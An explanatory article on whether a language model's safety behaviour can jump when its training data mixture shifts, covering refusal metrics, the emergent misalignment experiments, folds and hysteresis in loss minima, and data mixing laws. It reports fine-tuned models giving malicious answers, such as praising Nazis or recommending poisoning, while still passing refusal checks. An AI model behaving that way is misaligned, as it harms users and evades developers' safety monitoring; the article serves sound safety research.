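# Can a language model's safety behaviour change abruptly when its training data mixture shifts slightly?

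## What it would mean for safety behaviour to jump

A large language model is a neural network that computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. These probabilities depend on the network's weights, millions or billions of adjustable numbers that developers set by training the network on sources such as web pages, program code and sample conversations. How much of each source they use affects the model's safety behaviour, meaning whether it refuses harmful requests and gives honest, harmless answers. Developers often revise these proportions. If small revisions always had small effects, a safety test of one model would be good evidence about the next, but if behaviour can jump, meaning that a small revision can change it abruptly, each new model needs its own test.

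### Training and the choice of data

Training usually begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict an enormous body of text. The training loss measures how badly it predicts. For a passage of tokens $z_1, \dots, z_T$ and weights $\theta$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}).$$

A token the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one it gave a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training changes the weights in small steps that lower the sum. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset, such as a few thousand requests with good answers. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the computer scientist Maarten Buyl says the amounts of data used in the original training and in fine-tuning are "many orders of magnitude apart".

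The data mixture is the set of sources together with the share of each, a number between 0 and 1. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the method they built to choose the mixture for the open Olmo 3 models. They write a mixture as a list of shares that add up to 1, so that a training run on $R$ tokens takes $p_i R$ of them from source $i$. With only two sources, A and B, and a share $s$ for B, the average loss per token is

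$$L(\theta; s) = (1-s)\,L_A(\theta) + s\,L_B(\theta).$$

For any fixed weights, raising $s$ by a small amount $\Delta s$ changes the loss by $\Delta s\,(L_B - L_A)$, which is also small. But each new mixture means a new training run, which can end at different weights. Usually these are close to the old ones. In some cases, a tiny change in the loss moves the best reachable weights far away, and behaviour may change with them. Theorists distinguish two such cases, a fold and an exchange of minima.

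Developers cannot check every mixture for a jump because, according to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), full-scale pre-training of all the candidates is not feasible. Instead, they train small trial models on different mixtures, fit a regression that predicts performance from each source's share, and pick the mixture with the best prediction. For 24 sources, the default recipe of Chen and colleagues calls for 75 trial models, each with 30 million parameters (weights). *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) treats each trial run as one point on a surface over all possible shares. It states the assumption behind the practice, which is that a mixture that does relatively well for a small model will do relatively well for a large one.

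Chen and colleagues tested that assumption by comparing how data mixtures ranked when used to train small trial models and models of a billion parameters. The order was much the same for trial models with at least 15 million parameters, with a rank correlation above 0.89. For trial models of one million parameters, the correlation was 0.73. These rankings were based on how well a model predicts correct answers in mathematics, code and common-sense questions, and did not include refusals. The regression that Chen and colleagues prefer is also a smooth function of each data source's share of the mixture, so if some behaviour changed abruptly between two trial runs, the fitted surface would show a gradual change there.

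### Turning behaviour into a rate

To measure refusals, a researcher sends the model a fixed list of harmful requests and counts how many it refuses. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) uses a second language model with written criteria to label each reply "comply", "refuse" or "ambiguous". A reply counts as compliance if it opens with a disclaimer but then supplies the dangerous content, and as a refusal if it stays on the topic but leaves out the usable details.

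Anthropic publishes a figure of this kind in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report that accompanies the model. The harmless response rate is the percentage of harmful prompts that the model answered without facilitating the harm. It was 94.67%, give or take 0.73 points, without standing instructions, and 99.53% in the company's consumer app, where standing instructions include some on safety. Because the rate depends on the test conditions, a comparison between two training mixtures must use the same conditions for both. Anthropic also reports how often the model refuses harmless requests on sensitive subjects (0% without the standing instructions), since a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first measure.

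Some researchers report the opposite quantity, the percentage of harmful requests that succeed. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the small open model Qwen3-1.7B on about 10,000 examples and varied the mix of safety and general examples. Harmful requests succeeded 8.0% of the time with only safety examples, 17.2% with equal numbers of each, and 37.3% with only general examples.

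Another way to measure safety behaviour is to ask the model innocent questions, such as what to do when bored, and look for malicious answers. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, good intentions towards people) and for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts an answer as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50. The coherence condition excludes gibberish. Because of the alignment cut-off, a gradual decline in alignment scores can go unrecorded until answers start to score below 30.

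Other groups measure misalignment differently. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) uses 44 prompts and a stricter judge, which counts an answer as misaligned only if it shows malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promotes illegal or unethical acts. Its misalignment rates are therefore not directly comparable with those from other tests.

### The insecure-code experiment

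Much of the interest in abrupt changes goes back to an experiment by Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for simple code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model about other things. Quanta Magazine reports that it gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. Some answers praised Nazis or recommended poisoning a husband. GPT-4o without the fine-tuning almost never gave misaligned answers. Betley and colleagues used the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly bad data.

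In his talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Owain Evans, a co-author of the work, describes two control experiments. Fine-tuning on secure code produced no misalignment, and fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had openly requested for a stated reason produced essentially none. Evans adds that the misaligned model still refused most harmful requests, so a developer who watched only the refusal rate could have missed the misalignment.

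There is some dispute over what the effect is. Based on a repeat of the fine-tuning, the Alignment Forum post *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues that the model had lost its inhibitions and gone back towards imitating ordinary human text. One of the original authors replied that they had claimed only that the model misbehaves more often than the controls, not that it always does. That narrower claim is the useful one for measuring a jump, and the comparison with a control is essential. *Position* (2026) found misaligned answers at rates of 5.88% and 4.52% after fine-tuning on unusual aesthetic preferences and scatological ones, so a few per cent of bad answers need not point to malicious data.

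The experiment was not designed to show whether the change was abrupt, since it tested insecure-code shares of only 0 and 1. Evans reports that the rate of misaligned answers rose gradually over the course of training, and The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* adds that 500 distinct examples produced little misalignment while 6,000 produced a lot. But these results concern training time and the number of distinct examples, not the share of insecure code. In a series of runs with different shares, behaviour could change gradually during each run and still end up sharply different from one share to the next.

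Quanta Magazine reports that GPT-4o mini, a scaled-down version of GPT-4o, showed no emergent misalignment unless the question specifically asked for code. A developer who had first tried the data on the smaller model would probably have been reassured.

### Four meanings of "abrupt"

Suppose a researcher does a sweep, a series of training runs that differ only in one setting, here the share $s$ of bad data. Each run also has a seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the examples. The misalignment rate of the run with share $s$ and seed $k$ is $r(s,k)$, and its average over many seeds is $m(s)$. People who call a change in safety behaviour abrupt may mean any of four things.

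It may just be steep. Take a made-up curve on which the average rate, in per cent, is

$$m(s) = \frac{40}{1 + e^{-(s-0.38)/0.005}}.$$

This curve rises from almost 0% at a share of 0.35 to almost 40% at 0.40, which would alarm any developer, but it is still continuous. A step of 0.01 across the middle raises the rate by about 18 points, while a step of 0.001 raises it by 2. A researcher can recognise such a curve by adding runs inside the steep stretch and checking whether the gap in rate between neighbouring runs shrinks as their shares get closer. The dataset's size limits how close the shares can get. With 6,000 examples, the smallest possible change of share is one example, or about 0.00017.

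A jump can also occur between single runs at the same share. For example, if half of the seeds at $s = 0.38$ give models that score 0% and the other half give models that score 40%, the results are bimodal. The average is 20%, though no model behaves that way, and if the proportion of bad runs grows steadily with the share, the average will follow a smooth curve. Detecting the split requires training many models at one share and looking at all the individual results. Three models are often too few, because with even odds all three land in the same cluster a quarter of the time. For a developer, the practical danger is that retraining with an unchanged recipe can produce a model from the other cluster.

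A jump in the average over many seeds is a stronger claim. It means that $m(s)$ approaches one value as $s$ rises towards some critical share and a different value as $s$ falls towards it, so finer spacing does not close the gap. Showing this takes both a fine sweep and many seeds, because the average has to be accurate enough to distinguish a jump from noise. If runs split evenly between 0% and 40%, their standard deviation is 20 percentage points, and the standard error of an average over $n$ runs is $20/\sqrt{n}$, which is 11.5 points for three runs and 2.2 for eighty.

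Finally, a jump may not reverse at the share where it happened. Suppose a developer raises the share of bad data step by step as training continues, and the rate jumps at 0.38. The developer then lowers the share again, but the rate drops back only at 0.20. This is hysteresis, which means that a result depends on the direction from which a setting was reached. Between 0.20 and 0.38, two models on the same current mixture would behave differently because of their histories, so returning to a share just below 0.38 would not restore the old behaviour. Separate runs from a common starting point cannot reveal hysteresis, because none of them has come from a higher share. The experiment has to raise and then lower the share for a single model, and stay at each share until the rate settles. Otherwise a model that responds slowly will look like one with hysteresis.

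### Why a coarse sweep leaves the question open

Published sweeps tend to test only a handful of shares, so their results can fit both a gradual change and a jump. Suppose a sweep finds a misalignment rate of 0% at a share of 0.25 and 40% at 0.50. Both results fit a straight line that rises 1.6 percentage points for every 0.01 of share, but they also fit the steep curve above and a true jump at 0.38.

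| Share of bad data | Straight ramp | Steep curve | Jump at 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.35 | 16% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.40 | 24% | 39.3% | 40% |
| 0.45 | 32% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.50 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Testing four more shares would distinguish a ramp from a steep curve or a jump. It would barely help to tell the steep curve from the jump, because at this spacing the two always differ by less than a percentage point. Testing only one more share, halfway along at 0.375, could mislead, because an average of 20% there would fit either a ramp or an even split between harmless and badly misaligned runs.

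All this assumes exact measurements, but real ones are noisy. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, sample 100 answers to each of eight questions. If none of the 800 answers is misaligned, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, treating the answers as independent. More answers would narrow that margin but would not remove the sometimes considerable differences between training runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five Llama-1B models fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings had harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed. If those two scores had come from single runs at neighbouring shares, the difference would have looked like an effect of the data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which measures accuracy rather than safety, found that the variation between seeds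 was roughly twice the sampling error researchers usually quote.

Averaging over questions can also make a jump look small. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that emergent misalignment is uneven across questions. If one question in eight went from 0% to 80% misaligned answers at some data share while the rest did not change, the overall rate would rise by only 10 percentage points.

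The word "threshold" also needs care. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) concludes that performance and alignment can deteriorate by an order of magnitude or more once over 10–25% of the fine-tuning data is incorrect. One can set a tolerance on any rising curve, including a straight line, so a threshold in this sense is compatible with every column of the table. The conclusion may still be sound advice about how much bad data to tolerate.

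## The mathematics of following a minimum as data weights change

The result of a sweep depends largely on how the trained weights move as the share changes. Suppose training always ends at a minimum, a setting of the weights from which no small change lowers the loss. We can then use calculus to find how fast the minimum moves as the share changes, and where that speed becomes infinite.

### How fast a minimum moves

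Let $x$ stand for the full list of weights ($\theta$ in the earlier formulas), so that the two-source loss from before reads

$$L(x,s) = (1-s)\,L_A(x) + s\,L_B(x).$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. At a minimum every slope is zero, so

$$(1-s)\,\nabla L_A(x) + s\,\nabla L_B(x) = 0.$$

Neither source's gradient has to be zero by itself. Usually A pulls the weights one way and B the other, and the minimum lies where the pulls balance. When the share of B rises, the balance point shifts. To find how far, treat the minimum as a path $x(s)$ and differentiate the equation with respect to $s$:

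$$H\,\frac{dx}{ds} + \nabla L_B - \nabla L_A = 0.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If $H$ has an inverse, then

$$\frac{dx}{ds} = -H^{-1}\,(\nabla L_B - \nabla L_A).$$

The implicit function theorem guarantees a smooth path of minima around any share where $H$ is invertible. A model that stays on this path cannot jump there, and neither can its probability of giving a particular reply, because that probability depends smoothly on the model's weights.

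The formula is easier to read in the special directions $v_i$ along which the loss curves independently. The curvatures $\lambda_i$ in these directions are the eigenvalues of $H$, and

$$\frac{dx}{ds} = -\sum_i \frac{v_i\cdot(\nabla L_B - \nabla L_A)}{\lambda_i}\,v_i.$$

Each term is a push divided by a curvature. A push of 1 moves the weights at a speed of 0.5 when the curvature is 2, and at a speed of 100 when the curvature is 0.01. If the smallest eigenvalue falls to zero while the difference between the sources still pushes along its eigenvector, the speed grows without limit.

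Statisticians know this formula as the influence function, which estimates how a fitted model would change if one training example counted for slightly less. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) derives it from the same theorem. Reducing an example's weight by $\epsilon$ moves the minimum by $\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla \ell$, where $\ell$ is the loss on that example, and leaving out one of $N$ examples corresponds to $\epsilon = 1/N$. Raising the share of B by $\Delta s$ takes that much weight from A and gives it to B, and the two effects add up to the formula above. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method to machine learning, and researchers have since used it to explain predictions and find mislabelled data.

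### A model with one weight

A made-up model with a single weight shows what happens when the curvature reaches zero. Let negative $x$ mean that the model is safe and positive $x$ that it is unsafe, and let

$$L_A = \tfrac14(x^2-1)^2 + x, \qquad L_B = \tfrac14(x^2-1)^2 - x.$$

The term that both losses share has two valleys, at $-1$ and $1$. Source A tilts the landscape towards the safe valley and source B towards the unsafe one. (These losses can be negative, but adding a constant to both would change nothing below.) The mixture has the loss $\tfrac14(x^2-1)^2 + (1-2s)x$, and its slope is zero where

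$$x^3 - x + (1-2s) = 0.$$

The curvature is $3x^2-1$ and the two gradients differ by $-2$, so a minimum moves at a speed of $2/(3x^2-1)$.

| Share $s$ | Safe minimum | Hilltop | Unsafe minimum | Curvature at safe minimum | Speed of safe minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.32 | none | none | 4.26 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | −1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.644 | −0.80 | −0.32 | 1.12 | 0.92 | 2.2 |
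| 0.692 | −0.60 | −0.55 | 1.15 | 0.08 | 25 |
| 0.700 | none | none | 1.16 | – | – |

The hilltop between the valleys also has zero slope, but it is unstable because any small nudge sends the weight downhill. As the share rises, the hilltop and the safe minimum move closer together, until they merge at $x = -0.58$ and vanish when the share reaches about 0.6925. Mathematicians call this a fold. Beyond it, only the unsafe minimum remains, so further training carries the weight from $-0.58$ to 1.15.

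If the developer lowers the share, the model stays in the unsafe minimum at 0.6925 because that minimum still exists there. The minimum lasts until a share of about 0.3075, where it meets the hilltop at $x = 0.58$, and the weight then drops back to $-1.15$. This dependence on the direction of change is called hysteresis, and it occurs for shares between the two folds.

At a share of 0.5 the two minima are equally deep. The safe one is lower below that share, and the unsafe one is lower above it. This exchange of minima does not show up in the speed formula, since at 0.5 both minima have a curvature of 2 and move at a speed of 1. A developer watching the curvature of a safe model would see nothing unusual as the unsafe minimum became the lower one. The model would stay in the safe minimum unless noise in training carried it over the hilltop, which at this share is 0.25 higher than the minima.

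### Tracing the path round a fold

Path-following, or numerical continuation, computes a curve of minima step by step. A predictor step uses the speed formula to guess the next minimum, and corrector steps improve the guess. From $x=-1$ at a share of 0.5, the predictor step gives $-0.9$ at a share of 0.6. The usual corrector is Newton's method, which subtracts the slope divided by the curvature. One Newton step gives $-0.8797$ and a second gives $-0.8789$, which is correct to four decimal places.

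Near a fold this scheme fails. At a share of 0.692 the speed is 25, so a step of 0.01 in the share sends the guess to $-0.35$, and at the new share there is no safe minimum left to find. Pseudo-arclength continuation avoids the difficulty by treating the share as another unknown and taking steps of fixed length $\Delta\sigma$ along the curve. From a known point $(x_0, s_0)$, with the curve heading in the direction $(\dot x, \dot s)$, the corrector solves

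$$\nabla L(x,s) = 0, \qquad \dot x\cdot(x-x_0) + \dot s\,(s-s_0) = \Delta\sigma.$$

The extra equation keeps the system solvable at a fold, even though $H$ has no inverse there, so the calculation can continue as the share stops rising and begins to fall. In the example, the computed curve follows the safe minima up to a share of 0.6925, turns back along the hilltops to 0.3075, and turns again onto the unsafe minima. One calculation therefore finds both folds and both ends of the hysteresis loop. Ordinary training cannot trace the middle stretch because it moves away from hilltops.

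For a network with $d$ weights, the Hessian has $d^2$ entries and inverting it takes on the order of $d^3$ operations, which Bae and colleagues call infeasible for modern networks. Researchers who follow minima in trained networks therefore tend to leave out the predictor. They change the setting slightly, train again from the last weights, and repeat, so training acts as the corrector. When this procedure reaches a fold, the weights jump to another minimum.

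### Why one changing share leads to folds

The fold in the example is not a peculiarity of the chosen curve. Suppose a single eigenvalue of $H$ reaches zero at a share $s_c$, in the direction $v$. In all other directions the loss still curves upwards and the weights adjust smoothly, so the question reduces to one equation for the displacement $a$ along $v$. With $\mu = s - s_c$, it reads

$$\alpha\mu + \beta a^2 + \dots = 0,$$

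where $\alpha = v\cdot(\nabla L_B - \nabla L_A)$ and $\beta$ is half the third derivative of the loss along $v$. A term in $a$ alone is missing because the curvature is zero. The solutions are approximately $a = \pm\sqrt{-\alpha\mu/\beta}$. On one side of $s_c$ there are two, a minimum and an unstable point, and on the other side there are none. The curvature at the minimum shrinks in proportion to the square root of the remaining distance to $s_c$, which is the basis of the warning signals that a later section examines.

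Anything other than a fold requires $\alpha$ or $\beta$ to be zero at the same share where the curvature vanishes. Varying the share alone can generally make the curvature zero, but not a second quantity at the same time, unless symmetry forces it. If the loss is the same for $a$ and $-a$, both terms vanish and the behaviour depends on the next terms in the expansion. A single minimum can then split into two that move apart (a pitchfork). In *The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold*, Alexander (2026) derives pitchforks and crossings of two paths for small networks, but assumes a path that continues through the singular point. Alexander notes that without this assumption, the generic case is the saddle-node, another name for the fold.

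Neural networks do have symmetries, so the exceptions matter. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, solved the case of linear networks, whose units only add up weighted inputs, trained with a penalty on large weights. With one hidden layer (a layer between input and output), the learned strength of each pattern in the data rises from zero continuously but with a sudden change of slope, called an onset. With two or more hidden layers, the strength jumps from zero.

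Ladewig and colleagues varied the penalty, but their formulas also cover a change in the data shares, because their loss depends on the data only through averages that mix in proportion to those shares. Under these formulas, the same data can produce a gradual change in one architecture and a jump in another. For example, suppose the penalty is 0.2 and a pattern has strength 1 in source B but is absent from source A. With one hidden layer, the learned strength is zero until B's share $s$ reaches 0.2, and $s - 0.2$ after that. With two hidden layers, a minimum that includes the pattern first exists at a share of 0.525 and becomes the lowest at 0.598, where the learned strength is 0.30. A two-layer model that has learned the pattern and continues training as B's share falls would keep it until the share fell to 0.525, then lose it abruptly.

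### What the total loss conceals

Let $V(s)$ be the lowest total loss that any setting of the weights can reach at share $s$. It might seem that $V$ must jump when the best model does, but it cannot. Choose two shares $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a share $s = ts_1 + (1-t)s_2$ between them. For fixed weights the loss is a straight line in $s$, so

$$L(x,s) = t\,L(x,s_1) + (1-t)\,L(x,s_2) \ge t\,V(s_1) + (1-t)\,V(s_2).$$

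This holds for every $x$, so $V(s) \ge t\,V(s_1) + (1-t)\,V(s_2)$. $V$ is therefore concave, meaning that its graph never dips below the line segment between any two of its points. A finite concave function on an interval can be discontinuous only at the endpoints, so $V$ has no jump for $s$ strictly between 0 and 1. Grünwald and Dawid give the same argument for a decision-maker's lowest expected loss in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*.

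In the one-weight model, the total loss at a share of 0.5 has its lowest value, 0, at both $x = -1$ and $x = 1$. But when the lowest minimum switches from safe to unsafe, the loss on source A jumps from $-1$ to 1, and the loss on source B drops from 1 to $-1$. A developer who plotted the total loss against the share would see only a corner, but measuring the loss on each source separately would reveal the switch.

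The proof concerns the lowest minimum, which is not always the one the model occupies. A model that stays in the safe valley up to the fold has a total loss of 0.33 there, while the loss at the unsafe minimum is $-0.42$. When the model moves to the unsafe minimum, its total loss does drop abruptly, by 0.75.

*Multiobjective Optimization and Phase Transitions* (Seoane and Solé, 2015) gives a geometric rule for when the lowest minimum jumps. Each possible model is a point whose coordinates are its losses on A and B. The models that cannot improve on one source without getting worse on the other form a curve, the Pareto front. Minimising a weighted sum of the two losses amounts to pushing a straight line against this front, with a tilt that depends on the share. If the front bulges towards low losses along its whole length, the contact point slides smoothly as the line tilts. If the front has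 a hollow, the line touches both rims at one particular share, and the contact point jumps between them as the share passes that value, so no share selects the models inside the hollow. A front that ends abruptly gives an onset. Seoane and Solé's earlier *A multiobjective optimization approach to statistical mechanics* (2013) attributes hysteresis to local minima that hold the system in place as the weighting moves back and forth.

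Sources that contradict each other do not necessarily create a hollow. Suppose both contain the same harmful request, which A answers with a refusal and B with compliance. If the model can set its probability $p$ of complying freely, it minimises $-(1-s)\log(1-p) - s\log p$, and the solution is $p = s$. Compliance then rises in exact proportion to the share. (If the developer always used the likeliest reply, compliance would still flip from never to always at a share of 0.5, even though the underlying probability changed smoothly.)

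A shortage of capacity can make the minimum jump as the data weights change. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) analyses linear networks in which several prediction tasks share one layer. With three tasks and a shared layer one unit wide, the achievable results form four surfaces. In the paper's example, the balanced compromise lies where three of these surfaces meet, and no weighting of the tasks leads to it. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task reaches its own best loss under any weighting, so there is no trade-off. The paper adds that this also holds for non-linear networks that are wide enough. A jump caused by competition for capacity, like the one in the synthetic-biography experiments discussed later, should therefore depend on the model's size.

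### Fresh runs and continued runs

The speed formula describes one model that continues training while the share changes. Most sweeps instead train a separate model at each share, and the jump can occur at a different share in the two procedures.

In the one-weight model, a fresh run ends up safe if it starts to the left of the hilltop. If runs start at random points between $-0.5$ and 0.5, they all end up safe below a share of about 0.31 and all end up unsafe above 0.69. In between, the proportion of safe runs falls gradually, and is 71% at a share of 0.4 and 50% at 0.5. This is the case described earlier, in which the results are bimodal but their average changes smoothly.

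In a fine-tuning sweep, every run normally starts from the same pre-trained model. If that model sits at $x=-1$, the outcome switches at the fold, where the share is 0.6925. If it sits at $-0.4$, the outcome switches at a share of 0.668, where the hilltop passes the starting point. A developer who measures the critical share with one starting model may therefore find that it doesn't apply to another, even when the fine-tuning data are identical.

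Ersoy and Wiesner (2025), in *Geometry of Learning*, compared the two procedures in small networks with 15 units per hidden layer. They increased the penalty on large weights and measured prediction error, but did not vary data shares or test safety. In networks with one hidden layer, the error rose smoothly until they stopped learning anything, while in networks with two, it jumped. The two-layer networks kept learning up to a higher penalty when each started from the weights of the previous one than when each started afresh. Near the jump, some networks that started afresh learned the task while others failed at the same penalty, as one would expect if two minima coexisted.

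Bae and colleagues also found that influence functions often failed to predict the result of retraining a neural network without a given example, in tests that included image classification and language modelling. Much of the discrepancy arose because retraining starts afresh, while the formula describes a small move from the existing minimum. This difference vanishes when the loss is strictly bowl-shaped, because there is only one minimum, but neural network losses do not have that shape.

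### Flat directions and unfinished training

A more basic objection is that a large network rarely has an isolated minimum. The weights can change in many directions without affecting the training loss. Alexander calculates that in a two-layer network with $d$ inputs and $m$ linear hidden units, $(m-1)d$ of the $md$ directions in the first layer are flat, which is 99% of them when $m = 100$. Without a penalty on the weights, the eigenvalues of $H$ in these directions are zero, so $H$ has no inverse and the speed formula is undefined.

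Some of the flatness is harmless. In a linear network, rotating the weights on one side of a hidden layer and undoing the rotation on the other side leaves every output unchanged. A weight penalty does not remove these flat directions. Ladewig and colleagues find three zero eigenvalues at a minimum of an 18-weight example with the penalty on. The loss on each source is also constant along these directions, so the push in the speed formula is zero and one can leave them out of the sum.

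Flat directions that do change the outputs are a bigger problem. Two settings of the weights may fit the training data equally well but produce different responses to a harmful request unlike anything in the data, so the training loss does not determine the safety behaviour. The point where a run ends in the flat region depends on the starting weights, the order of the examples and the training method. A new mixture could shift that point considerably even if no minimum vanishes, a possibility the one-weight model does not include.

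A common remedy, damping, adds a constant $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue before inverting $H$. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* reports a test with a damping of 0.01 on an image-recognition network that had not reached a minimum after 500,000 training steps. Some eigenvalues of its Hessian were zero or negative, but the influence estimates were still informative. Bae and colleagues point out that damping amounts to a penalty for moving away from the current weights. Damping also limits the computed speed, so it can hide a fold. With a damping of 1, the computed speed at the fold in the one-weight model is 2 instead of infinity.

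Developers also stop most runs before they reach a minimum, to save computing time or to avoid overfitting (learning the quirks of the training examples). If one of these models trains further on a new mixture, part of the change comes from the extra training. Bae and colleagues list this as another major reason why influence functions and retraining disagree. They found that the estimates closely match the result of a different procedure, which adjusts the existing model while penalising changes to its weights and predictions. For most networks, the remaining errors were at least ten times smaller than the other discrepancies. So in real networks the formula can accurately describe small adjustments to an existing model, but it is a poor guide to where a new run will end up.

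### What studies of trained networks have found

The clearest observations of jumping minima come from experiments that vary the weight penalty. Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, trained a network with two hidden layers of 128 units to recognise handwritten digits. They raised the penalty in small steps, each time continuing training from the previous weights. The error jumped at five main penalty values, and at each one the network lost the ability to recognise particular digits. Three models that started from different minima jumped at the same penalties, and a learning rate ten times higher made no difference. A gradual change in a training setting can therefore remove specific abilities abruptly, at least in a small image classifier.

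The evidence on the mechanism is less complete. Ersoy and colleagues attribute the jumps to an exchange of minima, but say the model typically moves somewhat after the exchange, depending on the learning rate, the algorithm and the starting weights. They tracked the fifty largest eigenvalues near one jump. Most stayed close to zero, and the fiftieth fell below zero as the jump approached. But these were eigenvalues of the error without the penalty, and a fold requires the smallest eigenvalue of the full loss, which includes the penalty, to reach zero. The same experiments support the flat-direction objection, since the team found paths between separately trained models along which the error hardly changed.

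Ladewig and colleagues re-examined these digit networks and found that the number of patterns in the weights changed in steps at the jumps, much as in their linear theory. Below a penalty of about 0.02, however, individual patterns no longer appeared suddenly and the linear description failed. The network's width may also matter. Alexander followed minima in two-layer networks while gradually replacing linear units with curved ones, and calculated where the smallest eigenvalue would reach zero. That point moved outwards in proportion to the number of hidden units, and with the penalty fixed at 0.01, it fell outside the range of possible settings at roughly 100 units. If the same held for data shares, some jumps in small models would not occur in large ones, but Alexander did not vary the data.

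Other work on bifurcations (qualitative changes in a system as a setting varies) studies the training steps or the network's internal state rather than the minimum itself. *Trajectory Alignment* (Song and Yun, 2023) studies the oscillation that begins when the largest curvature exceeds 2 divided by the step size of training. The minimum is still there, but the steps are too long to settle into it. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) covers recurrent networks, which feed their own state back in as input. It proves that, for one class of these networks, certain bifurcations in how the state evolves make the gradient explode or vanish, often with a sudden jump in the loss. Both effects can make a single training run look abrupt even if the final model varies smoothly with the data mixture.

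In *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network*, Essex, Janson and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent network of 81 units that stores memories as stable states. When they switched its training data from one set of six random patterns to another, bifurcations abruptly destroyed memories it had formed earlier. Similar losses also occurred during training on a single set. The switch replaced all the training data at once, so it does not show how the network would respond if the share of each set changed gradually.

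## Formulas that predict loss from the data mixture

The best evidence that models change smoothly with their data is that researchers can often predict the loss closely from each source's share of the training mixture, using formulas without jumps. If the loss changes smoothly, safety behaviour might too.

### The exponential law

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*, began with two sources, code from GitHub and general web pages. They trained models of 70 million and 160 million parameters at five GitHub shares between 0.25 and 0.75, then measured the loss on unseen text from each source. Once they had subtracted a constant from the losses, the logarithm of the remainder followed a straight line as the share changed. For any number of sources, they extended this to

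$$L_i = c_i + k_i \exp\Big(\sum_j t_{ij}\, s_j\Big),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on unseen text from source $i$ and $s_j$ is the share of source $j$. The constant $c_i$ is the part of the loss that no change of mixture can remove, and $k_i$ sets the size of the rest. Each $t_{ij}$ describes how training on source $j$ affects the loss on source $i$, and a negative value means that it helps. When Ye and colleagues fitted the formula to five broad categories of text, most categories had little effect on each other. Dialogue did help with internet text, while code and mathematics made prose harder to predict.

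Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the loss on code has $c = 0.8$ and $k = 1.5$, with $t = -3$ for code and $t = -0.5$ for web text. At a code share of 0.20, the weighted sum is $-3 \times 0.20 - 0.5 \times 0.80 = -1.0$, so the predicted loss is $0.8 + 1.5e^{-1.0} = 1.352$. At a share of 0.21, the sum is $-1.025$ and the loss is 1.338. The curve is steepest where there is no code, and even there, raising the code share by 0.01 lowers the loss by only 0.022.

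Ye and colleagues tested the formula on mixtures of GitHub code, books and web pages, varying the shares in steps of 0.125. They fitted it to 24 mixtures and predicted the losses for eight others. The average error was 0.037 on code, 0.007 on books and 0.008 on web pages. Always guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest losses in the fitted runs would have given errors of 0.88, 0.13 and 0.10.

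These errors are small, but a formula with a separate exponential for each source did about as well. Ye and colleagues expect many formulas to work, because shares lie between 0 and 1 and predicting a new mixture only requires interpolating between tested ones. Their result is therefore better evidence that the loss is smooth at the spacing of the mixtures they tested than that it follows this particular exponential.

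They also used the formula to choose how much Python code to add when training an existing model further. From runs on four mixtures, they calculated the share of Python at which the loss on the model's original data would stay the same, and a run at that share roughly matched the prediction. They call this share the critical proportion, although nothing changes abruptly there.

### Choosing a mixture from small runs

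Ye and colleagues used small models to choose a mixture for a model with a billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. They trained models of 70 million to 410 million parameters on 20 mixtures, using 30 billion tokens per run. For each mixture, they extrapolated the loss first to longer training and then to the larger model. Both extrapolations used a power law, $L = c + kx^{\alpha}$, where $x$ is the number of training steps or parameters. They then fitted the exponential formula to the extrapolated losses and picked the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. The large model trained on that mixture needed 73% of the training steps to match the final performance of one trained on the standard mixture.

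The extrapolation matters because the best mixture for a small model may not be the best for a large one. When Ye and colleagues ranked 20 mixtures at several model sizes, at most 10 kept the same order throughout. This is a stricter test than the rank correlations that Olmix reports, because it penalises swaps between almost equally good mixtures even though those swaps matter little.

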